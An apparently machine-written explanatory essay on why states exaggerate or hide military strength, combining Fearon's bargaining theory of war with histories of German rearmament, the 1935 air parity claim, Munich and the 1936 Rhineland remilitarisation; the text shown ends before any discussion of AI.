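# Military bluffs and concealed strength: what they did to crises and arms races, and what they suggest about AI

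## Why would a state misstate its military strength?

States often mislead each other about their military strength. Some exaggerate it, as the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev did in the late 1950s when he boasted of more long-range missiles than his country had built. Others hide it. In the autumn of 1950, China moved a large army into Korea before American commanders realized it was there. Germany did both within a few years, first concealing the rearmament that the Treaty of Versailles forbade and then overstating the result.

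In the study of international relations, misrepresentation means any deliberate attempt to make an opponent overestimate or underestimate a state's strength or its willingness to fight. Most of the theory treats it as a bargaining problem. Two states in a dispute are like a buyer and a seller haggling over a price, and each knows something about its own position that the other would like to know. Unlike the buyer and seller, the states can fight if they fail to agree.

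### The puzzle of costly war

Wars destroy lives and property, so both sides would have been better off agreeing beforehand to whatever division of territory or influence the war produced. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked what prevents such agreements.

His illustration is a game in which two players divide $100. Either player can refuse to bargain and go to war, which costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of taking the whole sum. War is therefore worth 0.5 × $100 − $20, or $30, to each player. Neither will accept less than that, and any split that gives each more than $30 leaves both better off than fighting. The settlements that both sides prefer to war make up the bargaining range. In general, if state A wins a war with probability *p*, and war costs the two sides *c*A and *c*B (measured as shares of the prize), A's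 share in this range runs from *p* − *c*A to *p* + *c*B. The width of the range is the sum of the two costs, so a more destructive war leaves more room for a deal.

The result assumes that the sides can divide the prize, or make up the difference with money or concessions elsewhere, and that their leaders don't enjoy gambling for its own sake. Fearon thought both conditions usually hold, though he allowed that Hitler may have been an exception to the second.

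Several familiar explanations of war do not explain why states choose an option that leaves both worse off. The absence of a world government, for example, explains only why they are free to fight. The historian Geoffrey Blainey argued that wars usually begin when two nations disagree about their relative strength. The $100 game partly supports this: if both players feel certain of victory, each values war at $80 and no split can satisfy them both. But they cannot both be right, and rational leaders would know that. If they pooled what they knew, they would arrive at one estimate and find the bargaining range again. An explanation of war therefore has to show why they do not share that information.

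Fearon argues that leaders have private information about their forces or determination, which the other side cannot observe. They also have an incentive to misrepresent it, because they want a good settlement as well as a peaceful one. A state may win concessions by appearing stronger than it is. It may also hide its real strength, because revealing it could give away the plan that strength depends on.

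His other main answer, the commitment problem, involves no deception. A state that will be much stronger in a few years would gladly promise not to exploit its future power, but nothing will hold it to that promise once it has the power. Its rival may therefore prefer to fight now, even if both agree on who is stronger today. Fearon suggests that Finland refused to give Stalin a few small islands in 1939 partly for a similar reason, because the Finns expected him to use the islands to press them for more.

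### A worked example

A small example shows how private information can turn a solvable dispute into a war. It simplifies a model in *Causes of War* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2024), two economists' survey of the formal theory.

A state and its opponent dispute a prize worth 1. Only the state knows whether it is strong or weak. A strong state wins a war with probability 0.6 and a weak one with probability 0.4. Each side loses 0.1 by fighting, whether or not it wins, so war is worth 0.5 to a strong state and 0.3 to a weak one. The opponent makes a single offer, and the two go to war if the state rejects it.

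Only two offers make sense for the opponent. It can offer a share of 0.5, which the state will accept whether it is strong or weak, or a share of 0.3, which the state will accept only if it is weak. An offer between the two gives away more than a weak state requires, and a strong state would still reject it.

| Opponent's offer | If the state is weak | If the state is strong |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Peace; the opponent keeps 0.5 | Peace; the opponent keeps 0.5 |
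| 0.3 | Peace; the opponent keeps 0.7 | War; the opponent expects 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3 |

Let *q* be the opponent's estimate of the chance that the state is strong. The low offer brings the opponent 0.7 × (1 − *q*) + 0.3 × *q* on average, or 0.7 − 0.4*q*. That beats the safe 0.5 whenever *q* is below 0.5. An opponent who puts the chance at one in four therefore offers 0.3 and expects 0.6. If the state is in fact strong, it rejects the offer and war follows, even though the opponent made the best choice given its estimate.

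The strong state would like to prevent this by saying that it is strong. The trouble is that a weak state would say the same. If the opponent believed the claim, a weak state would receive 0.5 in place of 0.3, a gain of 0.2 for a sentence that costs nothing to utter. The opponent knows this and discounts the claim, so a strong state that tells the truth gets no benefit from it. Fearon proved a more general version. He let the informed state make any announcement it liked before the other side chose its demand, and he found that the demand stayed the same whatever the announcement was, and so did the risk of war. (The proof covers cases in which the side making the demand does not choose at random.)

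In this example, the danger comes entirely from the rule that the opponent makes one final offer. A mediator could propose 0.5 to both sides and both would accept, because the opponent can never expect more than 0.5 from fighting. But if each side's loss from war were halved to 0.05, a strong state would insist on 0.55. To guarantee peace, a settlement would have to give a weak state 0.55 too, since a weak state could otherwise pretend to be strong. That would leave the opponent with 0.45, which is less than it expects from war if it thinks the state is probably weak. Baliga and Sjöström show that in such conditions no bargaining procedure can guarantee peace, even if the sides can sign binding treaties. If there is a one-in-four chance that the state is strong, the probability of war by their formula is at least one in ten.

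Uncertainty about resolve, a state's willingness to fight over the issue at stake, is in principle easier to manage than uncertainty about strength. If both sides agree on who would probably win and are unsure only how much the other minds the losses from fighting, both do better by dividing what is at stake in proportion to their chances of winning than by going to war. A mediator can propose that division without learning either side's secrets. Uncertainty about resolve can still lead to war if one side makes a take-it-or-leave-it demand.

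### Two crises that ended in war

Fearon illustrated the argument about strength with the war of 1904 between Japan and Russia. Russian leaders believed that they could almost certainly beat Japan. The Japanese chief of staff put his own side's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. Japan had much better intelligence about Russian forces in the region, and it knew better than any European power, except perhaps Britain, how much a decade of reform had improved its own army. Japan repeatedly offered compromises in 1903, but the Tsar conceded little because he and his advisers thought Japan too weak to fight. Japan could not correct them, because the Russians had no reason to believe what Japan said about the quality of its troops, and explaining how it meant to win would have spoiled the plan.

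The July crisis of 1914 was more about resolve than military strength. On 21 July the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. The warning was accurate but had little effect. Three days earlier the German foreign secretary, Gottlieb von Jagow, had written to his ambassador in London that there was "certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg." The German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, was hiding how firmly Germany stood behind Austria because he did not want Germany to look like the aggressor. For the same reason, he avoided asking Britain directly what it would do. In Fearon's account, the British foreign secretary may not have seen the need for a stronger warning until 29 July, when it would have been harder for both Austria and Germany to back down.

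These cases fit the theory, but Fearon himself was less sure that hidden strength mattered than that hidden resolve did. He reasoned that if hidden strength often mattered, leaders who met unexpected stubbornness in a crisis would conclude that the enemy was stronger than they had thought, and diplomatic records would show it. He knew of no clear instance, although leaders revise their view of an opponent's determination all the time. He suggested that honest disagreement among analysts over a very complicated question might explain more misjudgements of power than secrecy does.

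States nearly always have secrets and reasons to lie, yet most disputes end without war. Fearon accepted that his two mechanisms cannot by themselves explain why one crisis turns violent and another does not. In *War Is in the Error Term*, Erik Gartzke went further, arguing that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and that explaining a particular war is rather like explaining why a coin came up heads.

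### Exaggeration, concealment, bluff and fait accompli

Four kinds of behaviour tend to run together in accounts of crises. They have different purposes and they fail in different ways.

A state exaggerates its strength when it claims more or better forces than it has. It hopes the opponent will overestimate the state's chance of winning and so offer it more or leave it alone. The weak state that gets 0.5 in the worked example does this. Because the lie is about facts, an opponent with good enough intelligence can check it.

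Concealment means hiding forces, weapons or preparations that exist. It protects war plans and preserves the chance of a surprise attack. It can also help a state that is growing stronger and fears that its rivals will strike before it has finished. But it weakens the state's bargaining position in the meantime, because an opponent who sees weakness offers little, as Russia did in its talks with Japan before their war in 1904. Feigned weakness is a more active form of concealment, in which a strong state acts like a weak one during a crisis so that its opponent prepares less.

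A bluff is a threat or claim of strength that the sender could not or would not back if challenged. A bluff the sender could not back overlaps with exaggeration. In a bluff about resolve, the sender would not back the threat, though it may say nothing false about its forces. A government can lie about whether it would send its divisions into battle over a particular province even when everyone knows how many it has, because aerial photographs can't show whether it would use them.

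In a fait accompli, a state seizes the disputed object before any agreement, so its opponent must either fight or accept the loss. A state can do this without lying. Joseph II of Austria did not misrepresent his army when he sent troops into Bavaria in January 1778, but he misjudged his opponent's resolve. He believed the ageing Frederick of Prussia would not fight over Bavaria. Frederick did, and the War of the Bavarian Succession followed.

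Models of the fait accompli show the difference. Fearon shows that when the state that moves first knows everything about its opponent, it takes just as much as the opponent will tolerate, and no war results. If it does not know how much the opponent wants to avoid war, taking more brings a larger gain but a greater risk of war, and its best choice usually carries some risk. In Baliga and Sjöström's version, neither side has secrets. Each can try to commit itself irrevocably to demanding more than it holds, and each attempt succeeds with probability *q*. If the burden of trying is small enough, both try. War breaks out if both succeed, since neither can then back down, and this happens with probability *q*².

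A government can combine these methods, for instance by preparing a seizure in secret and then threatening anyone who objects. It helps to ask whether each part was a lie and, if so, what it was about.

### What an opponent has reason to believe

Economists call a statement "cheap talk" when the speaker gives up nothing by making it, whether it is true or false. The worked example includes the worst case, in which such a statement conveys no information. That result depends on the two sides competing for a single prize, so that whatever one side gains, the other loses.

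A state's claims about what it will fight for can be partly credible when two issues are in dispute. Trager (2010), in *Multi-Dimensional Diplomacy*, analyses a state that may care strongly about both issues, one of them or neither. In his numerical example, the target of a threat initially believes there is a 36 per cent chance that the state will fight unless it gets its way on both. In equilibrium, a state that cares about only one issue admits it and gives up the other, while a state that cares about neither bluffs and claims to care about both. Hearing that both issues matter still raises the target's estimate to 69 per cent, because it rules out the states that care about only one. President Kennedy did something similar in Vienna in 1961 when, trying to convince Khrushchev about Berlin, he told him that he was not talking about Laos.

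In *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy*, Trager argues that a threat over an important matter may cause a breach in relations that reaches well beyond the dispute. A state that cares little about the issue has reason to avoid that risk, so even a "costless" threat gives the listener some evidence that the state cares. A state that expects to bargain again may also value a reputation for honesty.

The more common remedy is a costly signal, an action that a weak or unwilling state would find too expensive or risky to imitate. In the worked example, the signal would have to lower a weak state's payoff by more than 0.2 to make faking it a bad choice. Much of this thinking goes back to the economist Thomas Schelling, who applied game theory to the Cold War in the 1950s and 1960s. He asked how the United States could convince anyone that it would risk nuclear destruction for an ally. He argued that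 a government can do this by making it impossible or ruinous to break its word.

*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon, 1997) distinguishes two kinds of signal, sinking costs and tying hands. A government sinks costs when it spends money on something like mobilisation before anyone challenges it, and it can't recover the money whatever happens next. A government that ties its hands is harmed only if it fails to follow through. Branislav Slantchev points out that real military moves often do both. The signals that best distinguish determined states from undetermined ones often make war more likely, so a state may risk war to prove that it is willing to fight.

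The best-known way of tying hands is through audience costs, the political damage a leader suffers at home for making a threat and then backing down. *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (Fearon, 1994) models a crisis as a contest of endurance in which backing down does more damage the longer the public confrontation lasts. A leader who stays in despite this growing risk reveals a real willingness to fight. Since voters can remove an elected leader, the model also implies that democracies can make more believable threats.

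It is unclear how well this describes actual governments. *Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War* recounts how scholars disagree about whether publics punish leaders for backing down and how to measure this. Leaders who expect heavy punishment try to avoid it, so researchers have few cases to observe. Reiter (2025) argues in *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility* that states mostly avoid tying their hands because they fear being dragged into the wrong war. He notes that every alliance treaty since 1945 is worded flexibly enough to let a member stay out of a war, and he thinks governments prefer to sink costs. If he is right, many threats that look binding leave the leader a way out, and opponents have more reason to suspect a bluff than Schelling's account suggests.

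Robert Jervis, another political scientist, looked at the problem from the observer's side in *The Logic of Images in International Relations* (1970). According to *Robert Jervis Illuminating the Dilemmas of International Politics*, a profile of him, he distinguished signals, which a state can easily send whether or not they are true, from indices, which observers believe because they are too hard to fake or too closely tied to what the state really is. (Fearon uses "signal" more broadly, and his costly signals are closer to Jervis's indices.) A minister's speech about the size of his air force is a signal, while the output of the aircraft factories and the number of trained pilots are indices. A government that wants to mislead a careful opponent about its air force therefore has to hide the factories and airfields or stage something that the opponent will mistake for an index.

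## How did Germany first hide and then exaggerate its rearmament?

Between 1919 and early 1935, German governments hid the weapons they were developing and the men they were training to use them. Then, in March 1935, Hitler's government announced that it had an air force, brought back conscription and falsely told British ministers that it already matched Britain in the air.

Each policy suited the stage that rearmament had reached. In the 1920s Germany was too weak to resist if France and its allies enforced the peace treaty, so it had good reason to hide its preparations. By 1935 the air force had grown too large to hide but was still unready for a major war. Germany now benefited from seeming stronger than it was, because its neighbours would be less likely to interfere while it caught up.

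### Evading the Treaty of Versailles

The Treaty of Versailles limited Germany's army to 100,000 men and banned it from having tanks, submarines or an air force, as Junge recounts in *Lipetsk, the hidden German flying school*. According to the RAF Museum's *The Rise of the Luftwaffe*, the army's commander, Hans von Seeckt, worked around these limits by building up a skilled officer corps that understood mechanised warfare while disguising its purpose. German firms built military aircraft abroad or passed them off as civil and sporting planes.

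Some of the money came from civilian departments. The Transport Ministry paid for the Dornier Do X, the largest flying boat in the world when it appeared in 1929, which Dornier built in a factory on the Swiss shore of Lake Constance. Under Hitler, the government hid much more spending. It paid arms manufacturers with "Mefo bills", IOUs issued through a shell company, which kept the debt out of the published budget.

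Germany did its most sensitive work in the Soviet Union. The two countries, both isolated after the First World War, began to cooperate secretly around the time of the Treaty of Rapallo in 1922. According to the University of Notre Dame's *Historian offers first deep dive into secret German Soviet alliance*, an account of Ian Johnson's research, the Soviet Union hosted hundreds of German soldiers, engineers and scientists in return for technical expertise, capital and new military technology. War on the Rocks' *Sowing the Wind* lists four joint bases: a flying school at Lipetsk (about 500 kilometres south-east of Moscow), a centre for armoured warfare and two chemical weapons sites. German and Soviet officers lived and trained together there, while engineers took apart American, British and French equipment to learn how it worked.

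Hitler became chancellor in January 1933 and kept up the pretence for two more years. According to Weapons and Warfare, a military history blog, his government brought all branches of aviation under a new ministry on 10 May 1933, although Germany still officially had no air force.

In 1933 the government also used Germany's real weakness in the air to help make the case for building an air force. It claimed that foreign aeroplanes had dropped propaganda over the country, which had hardly any aircraft to stop them. Airminded's *The phantom phantom air raid* (2019) points out that nobody had even claimed to have seen the aeroplanes, and that the Nazis were themselves dropping propaganda on Austria at the time.

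### What Britain and France knew

News of Germany's secret rearmament leaked early. In December 1926, disclosures in the German parliament confirmed that German industry and the army had been working with the Soviet Union for years. By 1934 the French had details, probably from a source inside the German air ministry, of a German programme to build about 4,000 aircraft over two years.

British ministers were well informed too. A Cabinet paper in the Jewish Virtual Library collects dispatches from the Berlin embassy, beginning with an April 1933 forecast of Nazi policy. On 28 November 1934 Stanley Baldwin, a senior minister and soon to be prime minister, told the House of Commons that Germany was creating an air force. He said its size probably lay between two estimates, the lower of which was 600 military aircraft. *The 'Dreadful Note of Preparation'*, a chapter of the official history of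 the Royal Air Force (RAF) in the online archive ibiblio, gives a figure close to the lower estimate, 584 operational aircraft in the secret German air force that December.

Enforcing the treaty was much harder than detecting the breach. Allied arms inspectors had left Germany in 1927 and the last occupation troops in 1930, so a government that wanted to stop German rearmament in 1934 would have had to threaten an invasion. The British public was divided over whether to rearm. Ministers still hoped to negotiate a limit on air forces and thought it unwise to speak too frankly about Germany.

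French leaders worried less about the Luftwaffe, the German air force. The military historian Williamson Murray reports in *Strategy for Defeat* that as late as September 1937, a French military leader assured the British that anti-aircraft guns over the Maginot Line, France's frontier fortifications, would keep German aircraft out of the land battle. France's position had weakened in 1934, when Hitler signed a non-aggression pact with Poland. The political scientists Norrin Ripsman and Jack Levy have studied why Britain and France did not strike Germany early. The two countries faced that choice most plainly when German troops entered the Rhineland in 1936.

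Secrecy helped Germany even though the secret leaked. As long as Berlin denied having an air force, foreign governments that wanted to avoid a confrontation could act as if they had not noticed it. On 27 March 1935, just after Hitler had acknowledged the air force, the British air attaché in Berlin remarked that he could now see a warplane without causing diplomatic embarrassment.

### The claim of parity

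Sir John Simon, the British foreign secretary, and his colleague Anthony Eden had gone to Berlin that week to discuss an agreement on air forces. Weapons and Warfare carries a first-person account, apparently Eden's. When Simon asked how strong the German air force was, Hitler hesitated, then replied that it had reached parity with Great Britain. Eden heard no triumph in his voice. Hitler also said that he was aiming for parity with France.

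Simon confirmed the claim in Parliament on 3 April, according to Hansard (1935), the official record of debates. Another member asked him about conflicting statements from the German embassy in London. Sir Philip Sassoon, who spoke for the Air Ministry in the Commons, said that precise German figures were very difficult to get. He added that first-line strength, the number of aircraft in operational squadrons excluding reserves and trainers, was only one factor in an air force's military value (Hansard, *Great Britain and Germany air strength*).

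Germany was far from parity with the RAF on a like-for-like count. It had 584 operational aircraft in December, and its factories were making only about 200 aircraft a month, including trainers and civil machines. The official history therefore concludes that Germany had no more than 1,000 operational aircraft in March 1935. The RAF had at least 3,000, counting reserves. Weapons and Warfare gives a lower German figure of about 500 aircraft, of which 200 were operational first-line types.

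Hitler may have lied, but according to the official history, he more likely compared Germany's total with Britain's first line. The evidence given is that Erhard Milch, who ran the German air ministry under Hermann Göring, later played the claim down. This explanation is plausible because the RAF's first line at home was 564 aircraft in 1934, so anyone who compared every German operational aircraft with it would have found near parity.

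Hitler exaggerated Germany's existing strength but understated its plans, since he meant to go well beyond parity with France. The exaggeration would make other countries hesitate to use force against Germany, and the understatement would give them less reason to build large air forces of their own.

The claim was especially awkward for Baldwin because he had promised in March 1934 that Britain would not be inferior in the air to any country within striking distance. Winston Churchill, then outside the government, quoted that promise to ministers in a speech on 2 May 1935 (International Churchill Society, 1935). The Air Staff, the RAF's senior planners, correctly maintained that Britain was still considerably stronger, but the Cabinet preferred to believe Hitler. On 22 May Baldwin told the Commons that he had been completely wrong about how fast German production would grow, and that his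 only facts came from Hitler himself.

### Claimed, estimated and actual numbers

The RAF's official historian knew of no official German report of air strength for any date between December 1934 and August 1938, so the figure for March 1935 is inferred from aircraft production.

| Date | German claim | Outside estimate | Later finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 1934 | Officially no air force | Baldwin's lower figure: 600 military aircraft | 584 operational aircraft |
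| March 1935 | Parity with Britain (official British first line: 1,020) | Air Staff: RAF still considerably stronger | Under 1,000 operational aircraft |
| August 1938 | No number, but displays of strength for visitors | French air force chief: his own force would barely last a week | 2,847 first-line aircraft, with 57 per cent of the force ready to fly |
| September 1939 | No comparable public figure | At least 4,300 first-line aircraft, in Churchill's biographer's later account | 3,609 first-line aircraft, or 2,893 serviceable combat aircraft |

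The British total for March 1935 comes from Sassoon's speech on the air budget, which The Spectator's *British Strength in the Air* (1935) reported. The German first-line totals for 1938 and 1939 come from German Air Ministry records in HyperWar's *Development of German Air Power, 1933–34*.

The figures in the last row depend heavily on which aircraft one counts. Martin Gilbert, Churchill's biographer, argued that Churchill's warnings had been right and that Germany did have at least 4,300 first-line aircraft when war broke out. Overy (1984), in *German Air Strength 1933 to 1939*, put the true figure at 2,893 serviceable combat aircraft. The German records give 3,609, presumably because they include aircraft under repair, and adding transports brings the total to 4,161. According to notes in the ibiblio archive, British and German totals also differ because the British gave the number of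 aircraft that squadrons were supposed to have, while the Germans gave the number they actually had.

According to a reviewer's summary of Wark's *The Ultimate Enemy* (2010), a study of British intelligence on Nazi Germany, the intelligence agencies badly underestimated German rearmament at first and later wildly overestimated it. By this account, they decided on the eve of war, largely as a matter of faith, that Britain would win.

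German deception can explain only part of this. In *British Military and Economic Intelligence* (1984), Wark describes how each of the three armed services gathered its own intelligence while a separate centre studied the German economy. For most of the decade, the chiefs of staff merely compiled the results. The RAF's planners also worked from a worst case in which Germany would open a war with a huge air attack and force Britain to surrender within weeks. This fits Fearon's suspicion that many misjudgements of power come from honest disagreement over a complicated question. Germany made such disagreements even harder to settle by treating the export of information about its air force as a form of treason.

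Hitler's account of German air power also became less false over time. German factories built no combat aircraft in 1933, 1,823 in 1935 and 3,350 in 1938. An observer who believed him in March 1935 would have been roughly right about where Germany was heading, though wrong about its air strength at the time.

### The effect on British rearmament

Britain had tried its own display of strength before Hitler made his claim. In July 1934 the government announced an expansion of the RAF that put nearly everything into first-line squadrons and only £1.2 million over five years into reserves. A ministerial committee had argued that "the mere announcement" of a large increase would deter Germany, but Hitler sped up his programme.

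Hitler's claim of parity led Britain to plan a faster air expansion than the Air Staff wanted. In May 1935 the Cabinet adopted a target of 1,512 first-line aircraft based in Britain by March 1937. The Air Staff had proposed March 1939, because it thought the Germans would need two extra years to make a force of that size ready for war. It also feared that rapid growth would fill the RAF with novices and outdated aircraft. Ministers who believed Hitler insisted on the earlier date.

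Hitler also influenced the size of the target. British planners chose about 1,500 aircraft because he had said he wanted to equal France, whose first line they estimated at 1,500. They set aside Göring's statement that Germany would match France at 2,000 aircraft by the end of 1935. Churchill repeatedly attacked the estimate as too low. Hitler's boast about Germany's existing strength hurried British rearmament, but his modest stated aim of equalling France helped to limit it.

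The hurry produced an unbalanced force, since the May 1935 plan again included few reserves. In March 1937 a newspaper correspondent, in a report held in the archive Papers Past, put the German first line at no more than 1,200 aircraft and understood that the Air Ministry's estimate was very close to that. Only a quarter of those aircraft were modern, high-performance types. France fared worse, because its panic orders between 1933 and 1935 left it with hundreds of aircraft that were out of date by 1938.

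The exaggeration is a weaker explanation for Britain's later and larger efforts. In February 1936 the Cabinet approved £50 million for reserves and began having car manufacturers build aircraft factories. By then it was reacting to Germany's actual growth, Italy's quarrel with Britain over Abyssinia, and Japanese pressure in the Far East. Output rose sharply only after Germany annexed Austria in March 1938, when the government stopped insisting that rearmament must not disturb normal trade. British factories built 158 aircraft in April 1938 and nearly 800 a month by the outbreak of war, matching German production.

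### Impressing foreign visitors

Göring said that what mattered was to have large numbers of aircraft "to impress Hitler and to enable Hitler, in turn, to impress the world." His advisers wanted to devote 20 to 30 per cent of production to spare parts, but he refused, and the factories made complete aircraft for front-line squadrons instead. The resulting shortage of spares was hard for visitors to see. A report after the Czech crisis of 1938 found that depots held only 4 or 5 per cent as many engines as were in service.

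In Jervis's terms, rows of new bombers on an airfield looked like an index, something too expensive to fake. The aircraft were real, but a visitor who counted them would overestimate the force's strength, because many could not fly and many crews could not yet operate them. On 1 August 1938, 49 per cent of German bombers and 70 per cent of fighters were ready to fly. If the overall readiness rate of 57 per cent applied to the 2,847 first-line aircraft in the German records, about 1,600 were usable. The Luftwaffe had barely two-thirds of the crews it was supposed to have, and over 40 per cent of those were not fully operational.

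General Joseph Vuillemin, the chief of the French air force, arrived two weeks later to tour German air force bases and aircraft plants. A photograph in the Dutch collection NIOD, *General Vuillemin arrived in Berlin* (1938), shows Milch receiving him with military honours at Staaken aerodrome on 16 August. During one flight, a new German fighter sped past his transport. In London, The Spectator's *The German Transatlantic Flight* (1938) called the visit a pleasant change from other news about Germany.

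The tour took place during a campaign to intimidate Czechoslovakia and its allies. Germany publicised its army's summer manoeuvres and emphasised that reservists were taking part, according to Phillips (2018) in *Eighty years ago Berlin shares plummet*. Vuillemin had a long-standing invitation, and his hosts gave him a full display of the Luftwaffe's strength. He reported to Paris that his own force would barely survive a week of fighting against it. MILAVIA's *French Air Force before WW2* says that the French prime minister, Édouard Daladier, took a letter from Vuillemin saying this to Munich. That detail is doubtful, because MILAVIA is an enthusiasts' site and wrongly puts the visit in the spring.

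Vuillemin had good reason to be gloomy about the French air force. Murray (2014) judges that France was two years behind Germany in developing aircraft. The German display made the gap look wider, but a more honest tour would probably have worried him too.

### Fear of bombing and the Munich agreement

In September 1938 Hitler threatened war unless Czechoslovakia gave up the Sudetenland, its largely German-speaking border region. Britain and France agreed at Munich at the end of the month to let him take it. Historians dispute how far the fear of German bombers explains their decision.

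There is good evidence that the fear was real. According to the minutes of a Cabinet meeting on 24 September, the prime minister, Neville Chamberlain, had imagined a German bomber following the same course as he flew home from Germany over London. People in London panicked at the height of the crisis. *The German Air Force*, an independent estimate from 1939, held that claims of German air superiority had helped shape opinion at the time of Munich, and complained of wild misstatements on the subject.

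In the bargaining model, a state can demand more when its opponent expects to suffer more in a war. The threat of bombing made Britain expect greater losses, so it could matter even to leaders who expected to win. Lord Halifax, the foreign secretary and a leading supporter of concessions, told colleagues several times that the Allies would probably win a war. He could believe this and still think that Czech territory was not worth the destruction of British cities.

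Murray gives more weight to other causes. Memories of the First World War made it hard for British and French leaders to believe that Hitler was willing to fight, and their military staffs sent them repeated pessimistic reports. He suspects that the British chiefs of staff made theirs overly pessimistic to get more money for defence. He also stresses how little Germany could have done to Britain in 1938. Its bombers were obsolete and would have had to fly from bases far from the Channel. One officer on the air staff responsible for attacking Britain thought the Luftwaffe could inflict only pinpricks.

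Those facts show that the fear of bombing was mistaken, not that it had no influence. Murray plays down its influence and blames military reports for the mood in London, but those reports were partly about air attack, so the two explanations overlap. They differ on whether Chamberlain would have acted differently if he had known the Luftwaffe's true condition.

The evidence on that point favours Murray. In March 1938 Chamberlain told his sister that he had given up any idea of a guarantee to Czechoslovakia because its geography meant that nothing Britain or France could do would stop the Germans from overrunning it. He later dismissed intelligence about how unprepared Germany was, some of it from the German general staff. He continued to seek a settlement even after the chiefs of staff produced a more hopeful paper on 23 September, which expressed confidence in the final outcome of a war.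 The reviewer of Wark's book also concludes that Chamberlain used intelligence to support what he already believed. Fear of German air power probably made concessions easier to defend and harder to oppose, especially in France, but accurate numbers alone would probably not have changed British policy.

Defenders of the Munich agreement argue that it gave Britain time to build the fighters that won the Battle of Britain in 1940. Murray replies that the Cabinet did little with the time. It ordered more fighters by extending a two-year contract to three years, which did not speed up production. The RAF's official history is more favourable, describing a new programme after Munich that concentrated on fighters and heavy bombers, although much of the growth in output before the war came from decisions made the previous spring. Germany also gained strength during the year. It went from three armoured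 divisions in 1938 to six a year later, and the Czech tanks it seized in March 1939 later equipped three of the ten armoured divisions that invaded France.

The success at Munich also misled the Germans. General Hellmuth Felmy, who was planning the air war against Britain in 1939, admitted that the Luftwaffe had none of the prerequisites for a successful bombing campaign. He still thought a massive attack on London might break British resistance, because he had seen the city panic the previous September. According to a history of the air war on ibiblio, Luftwaffe intelligence analysts believed that fear of air attack had contributed directly to the Western surrender at Munich. They suggested that a conflict in Eastern Europe might well stay local despite Western promises to defend the countries there. Germany invaded Poland in September 1939, and Britain and France declared war two days later.

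## Was the 1936 march into the Rhineland a bluff?

On 7 March 1936, German troops marched into the Rhineland, breaking two treaties. The Treaty of Versailles barred German forces and fortifications from German territory west of the Rhine and up to 50 kilometres east of it. Germany accepted the ban again, this time voluntarily, in the Locarno treaties of 1925, which Britain and Italy guaranteed. As long as the zone stayed demilitarised, a French army could enter western Germany almost unopposed, so Germany could not safely attack France's allies in the east.

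France protested but did not send its army. Later research has undermined parts of the popular postwar account of the march as a bluff, including its claim about Hitler's orders. According to that account, he sent a small force with orders to turn back if it met French troops, and France could have stopped him very easily.

### The forces that entered

Hitler told his war minister, Werner von Blomberg, about the plan on 5 February. According to Giro's *Frankreich und die Remilitarisierung des Rheinlandes* (2005), the generals welcomed the aim but thought Germany was not yet well enough armed to take the risk. Hitler had been thinking of the spring of 1937, but he brought the date forward because he considered Britain weak and busy with other problems, and France politically divided. He did not expect a military response, though he thought economic sanctions were possible. He also had a pretext,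 because the French parliament was about to ratify an alliance with the Soviet Union that he could present as a breach of Locarno.

The Germans prepared the march in great secrecy. Journalists who flew to the Rhineland to report on it believed they were going to a ship launch in Hamburg. At a quarter to ten on the morning of the march, French military intelligence was still passing on reports that Germany would act on 12 or 15 March, or on 1 April.

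Nineteen infantry battalions and thirteen artillery units took part in the march. The Military History Institute's bibliography, *Reoccupation of Rhineland, 7 Mar 1936*, lists totals of 30,000 men, from a French history published in 1938, and 35,000, from Churchill's memoirs. The U.S. Naval Institute's *German Occupation Rhineland* (1955) also gives 35,000, the equivalent of two divisions.

Three battalions, of at most 800 men each, went on to Aachen, Trier and Saarbrücken, near the western frontier. They were probably just the units sent farthest forward. Many accounts say that only these three crossed the Rhine, but German soldiers were also reported marching into Cologne and Bonn, whose centres are on the west bank.

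The zone already contained about 30,000 armed police, the Landespolizei. Blomberg had begun giving some of them secret military training and weapons in 1933, and the French military attaché specifically mentioned them in his report. Together, the soldiers and police numbered between 60,000 and 65,000.

German officials gave much lower numbers. William Shirer, an American journalist in Berlin, wrote in his diary that the German Foreign Office had lied three times that day to the French ambassador, André François-Poncet. It first told him of 2,000 troops, and later of 9,500 with some artillery. (The first figure may have covered only the three forward battalions, which had about that many men.) Shirer's own information was that Germany had sent about 50,000.

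The German government had good reason to understate the force. Britain and Italy had promised to act against a "flagrant violation" of the zone, and the German foreign minister, Konstantin von Neurath, had advised sending few troops so that the march would not look like one. The propaganda ministry told newspapers to avoid warlike pictures and not to list the units involved. A few days later, a Berlin correspondent passed on the war ministry's suggestions for articles about French security. Writers could mention that a harmless battalion training recruits in Saarbrücken faced French troops of every kind, but they were not to suggest to the French that Germany had cold feet or felt weak.

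### Would the Germans have retreated?

The French army chief, General Maurice Gamelin, moved thirteen divisions to reinforce the Maginot Line. When the news reached Berlin, Blomberg begged Hitler to pull back the battalions in Aachen, Trier and Saarbrücken. Hitler nearly gave the order. Neurath urged him to hold on, and Hitler asked whether the French had crossed the border. When he learned they had not, he told Blomberg Germany would wait until they did.

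Neurath had a reason for his calm that he did not tell Hitler about. In January, a French politician close to the prime minister at the time had told one of Neurath's officials that France would do nothing if Germany occupied the zone. Giro reports several other tips of this kind, all unconfirmed, and doubts that they ended the German leaders' uncertainty.

Accounts differ over what the German troops would have done if the French had marched. In the most familiar version, they had orders to leave at once. In others, the forward units would have resisted as they fell back. Lemay (2006), in *La remilitarisation de la Rhénanie en 1936*, argues that the troops never had orders to leave the Rhineland if France reacted strongly.

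The documents give some support to Lemay. At the postwar Nuremberg trials, according to a transcript on the website PHDN, prosecutors read out the beginning of Blomberg's order of 2 March 1936. The passage they read calls for a surprise move into garrisons in the zone and contains nothing about retreat. Blomberg had also issued a directive in October 1933, according to *The Organisation of Collective Self-Defence*, for armed resistance on land, at sea and in the air if other countries imposed sanctions on Germany.

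Even if the forward battalions had retreated across the Rhine, German troops could still have held the part of the zone on the east bank, a strip 50 kilometres wide. The French would then have had to cross a major river under fire to enforce the treaty. Hitler could therefore have given up Aachen and still fought for the rest of the Rhineland.

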